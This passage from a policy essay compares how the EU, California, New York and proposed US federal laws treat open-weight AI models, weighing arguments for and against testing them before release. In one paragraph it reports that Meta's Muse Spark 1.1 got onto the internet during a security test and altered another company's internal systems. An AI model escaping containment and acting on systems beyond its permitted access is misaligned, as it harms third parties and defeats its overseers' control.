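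Signatories also give outside evaluators free access after release, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

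Mistral signed the Code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and the original list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

#### Enforcement, and Chinese developers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

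The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and its preamble lists direct downloads as one way of doing this. It therefore covers Moonshot as fully as Mistral, but in practice the Commission has more influence over a company with European customers and offices, such as Alibaba, than over a small laboratory that posts free weights from Beijing. An order to withdraw a model would remove the official download but not existing copies.

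### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
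| Size of company | Any | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Open-weight exemption | Only below systemic risk | None | None |

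Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and describing outsiders' role in it. Smaller companies with a frontier model must publish a simpler report. New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

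These duties apply to open-weight models because California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The security duty covers only unreleased weights, which makes sense for the same reason it did in the 2023 White House commitments.

Neither state requires any outside testing, including government testing before release. A company could comply with California's reporting rule by truthfully stating that no outsider had assessed the model. It may also publish its report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for readers to prevent the release.

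The states' threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek's V3 used about one-thirtieth of that much computing, and a model using 50 billion parameters at a time would have to be trained on some 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Neither law limits its duties to American companies, though New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Alibaba and Tencent easily pass the revenue test. But to enforce either law against a Chinese company, a state attorney general would have to show that it had trained a model with enough computing, an amount the company may never have disclosed, and then collect a fine from a business with few assets in the United States.

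Other states may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Illinois legislature had passed its own frontier safety bill by June 2026. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on tests for unexpected dangerous behaviour.

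### The case for exempting open models

None of these laws requires developers to give their models to a government before release. The dispute over whether open models should face such a check has centred on the American review, which reportedly excluded them.

Supporters of open weights published their best-known appeal, an open letter, on 24 July 2026. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reported more than two dozen initial signatories, and Microsoft later put the number above 270. By August, every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Anthropic had signed. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, thus took the same position as Nvidia and Mistral.

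The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and that they free customers from depending on one supplier. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December, emphasising lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

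These are good reasons not to ban open models, but a test only delays access to a model that passes. The letter argues against prohibition and in favour of "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red-teaming. It concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". But its request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" conflicts with pre-release checks, because once weights are published, evidence of harm might arrive too late for much to be done.

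#### Defence

The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, also argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

Publishing a model gives it to attackers on the same day as defenders. A developer could instead let defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, although the organisations chosen for early access tend to be large. A small hospital might benefit more from repaired software than from a model it lacks the staff to use. Still, defenders do lose something when a model fails its test, and a fair review would have to weigh that loss against the danger.

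#### Competition with China

An essay on Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most universities, startups and governments cannot train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever models they can download.

This is a strong argument against a ban or a delay of many months, but a weaker one against a short review. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in under three weeks, and Moonshot planned to wait up to eleven days between launching Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights. American developers have more reason to worry about an unpredictable review, because officials working from secret rules could delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Public criteria and a fixed deadline would solve much of that problem without exempting anyone.

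#### Lower capability

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. If a small institute tested only models above a set level of ability, it would avoid spending time on weak models, open or closed, and would still test exceptions such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

#### Removable safeguards and limited jurisdiction

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote the most direct attack on the American exemption, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He rejects the claim that a review would be pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. He argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out in the first place.

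That comparison is not very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can cut off the customer. A better reply is that testing a model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, helps the developer decide whether to publish it at all.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies from using the banned models while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments ban many things they cannot eliminate. But model files are easier to spread than guns, because one person can copy a file for thousands of others at almost no cost. A ban would probably reduce casual use far more than use by determined criminals. It would work best before a model is published, and therefore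 mainly on developers whom the country imposing it can regulate.

### The case for checking open models too

The main argument is that nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake is permanent. Defenders of open models answer that closed ones are not safe either. The July letter points out that closed models can be breached, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and create single points of failure when people rely on only a few of them. These points are true and support testing closed models well, but they do not show that an equally capable open model needs less testing.

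OpenAI gave a more effective answer for gpt-oss, arguing that a release adds little risk when similar weights are already public. Regulators could accept this for a particular release, but would need test results to know whether it was true.

The narrowing lag is another reason for checks, because restricting a closed model helps for only a few months before an open-weight one catches up. Someone sceptical of regulation could argue instead that the ability will spread whatever one government does, so the money would be better spent on fixing software. Testing models and fixing software can both be worthwhile. Defenders can learn from an early test what is coming and roughly when, which helps them decide what to fix first, even if the government cannot stop the release.

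Fairness is also a concern, because two companies can apply very different standards to models of similar general ability. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with weapons. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the web version of Özcan and colleagues' report, notes that DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on overall benchmarks and came with few constraints. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4.

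MacCarthy finds the same inconsistency within one company. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the newer model less rigorously because of a business decision to release its weights.

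The best objection is that a startup that gives its model away may not be able to afford what OpenAI spends on testing. Rules written around the largest companies could entrench them, and closed developers would also benefit if regulation slowed their free competitors. But an exemption based on openness would equally help Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which can afford to test. A government that wanted more small developers could pay for their tests.

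### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ mainly in who would have to act, and each has an obvious way to fail:

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Developers that adopt the standard or are obliged to | No agreement on how much proof of safety is enough |
| Capability trigger | Developers of any model above a set level of ability | Developers abroad, and abilities the tests miss |
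| Checks on hosting platforms | Model libraries and cloud companies | Small models, private copies and foreign hosts |
| Export controls | American developers and exporters | Foreign models and weights already published |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above a computing threshold | Efficient models, and anything after publication |
| International agreement | Developers in every country that joins | Countries that stay out or do not enforce it |

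#### Tiered release and capability triggers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and otherwise to offer more limited access. They want a formal international standard eventually, and until then they want government institutes to set risk thresholds and testing methods, using tools such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

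This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate when a release is permanent. But nobody has settled what would count as proof. Testers cannot try every way of altering a model, so a strict standard might block almost every capable model, while a loose one might let developers release whatever they wanted.

A more modest proposal is a capability trigger, which would require a full review before release for any model that reached a fixed level of skill at hacking or biology after testers had altered it as an attacker would. The American executive order works roughly like this for hacking. Unlike a computing threshold, the trigger would cover a capable model that was trained efficiently. Every plausible candidate would need some testing, but a few days of automated tests could rule out most of them.

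#### Checks on hosting platforms

Most people get open-weight models from a few places. MacCarthy suggests that a government could ban a dangerous model from Hugging Face and from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are within reach of American law. The model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

Platform checks would work better for very large models such as Ergo, because many people who want to use them must rent the hardware, while smaller models run on machines that people own. Recognising a banned model is also difficult, because changing a single weight gives the file a new digital fingerprint, and a cloud company may not look at what its customers run on rented machines. Platform checks could slow a model's spread and keep it away from careless users, but they cannot replace a decision made before publication.

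#### Export controls

*The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones. Extending such controls to open weights would effectively end open release. Another essay on Just Security points out that developers would have to verify customers' identities, which is incompatible with a public download, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. The essay recommends judging each model separately.

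Export rules also cover only what leaves the United States, while the strongest open-weight models come from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. One such point would be before publication, when the government could issue an order to an American developer. Such orders can be broader than their purpose. The controls imposed on Anthropic in June cut off every customer in order to keep out foreigners.

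#### The FRONTIER Act

Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act addresses open weights most fully. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader discussion draft. Obernolte then introduced the narrower bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

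The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and adds duties as companies get bigger:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | A public safety report with each release, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion on AI | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and registration |
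| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion on AI | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The bill has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying". It also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if the change calls for reassessing catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that offered a model as a service and later published the weights would have to report twice. This improves on rules that treat a release as a single event.

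As in California, a developer could wait to publish the report until it releases the weights. The licensed verifier would assess the company's methods and safeguards as a whole and would not have to approve each model, but the government could order an extra assessment after a major change.

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk by events such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final one 90 days at a time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean ten years in prison.

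Such an order could keep dangerous weights private if it were issued before publication, but it would achieve much less afterwards. It would cover altered versions of the model and later models trained on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not normally bind a stranger with a copy on a private machine. The courts would have to decide whether a hosting platform that had been told of the order counted as acting together with the developer.

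Two details could weaken the bill further. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing. The bill also counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available". Developers could not treat information as public merely because another AI model provides it, but "help" is broader than information, so a developer might still argue that a rival's downloadable model had already made the same help public.

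The bill would also override state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, it would make emergency orders the only way for a president or agency to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent a repeat of the improvised action against Anthropic, unless officials cited a different reason. Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for targeting "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Many Chinese developers would probably fall below the bill's threshold or be hard to punish.

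#### Stronger bills in the Senate

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The principles Senator Cantwell set out in October include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

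Mandatory testing before release would suit open-weight models better than the FRONTIER Act's reports, because the testing would happen while the weights are still private. It would also give officials much more power over what companies may publish, so the standard for blocking a model and the right to appeal would be very important.

Whether federal law should override state law is a separate dispute. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They also urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Overriding state laws would change an open-weight developer's obligations most if the federal law that replaced them exempted that developer.

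#### International agreement

Every national proposal is hard to apply to developers in other countries. MacCarthy proposes that the United States and China cooperate on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, starting with safety talks due to begin that September. The two governments already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. He would also make access to the American market conditional on safety checks for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part.

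That threat would work on companies that sell services to Americans, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives away its weights and earns its money elsewhere. China's own interests may matter more. Its companies gain influence when the world builds on their models, but its government would also have to deal with criminals using them. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2025 that Beijing might eventually restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. An agreement could build on such restrictions by having each country test its own developers' models to a shared standard before publication. Each government would find it difficult to check that the other had done so, but once the weights were published, it could download them and repeat the tests.
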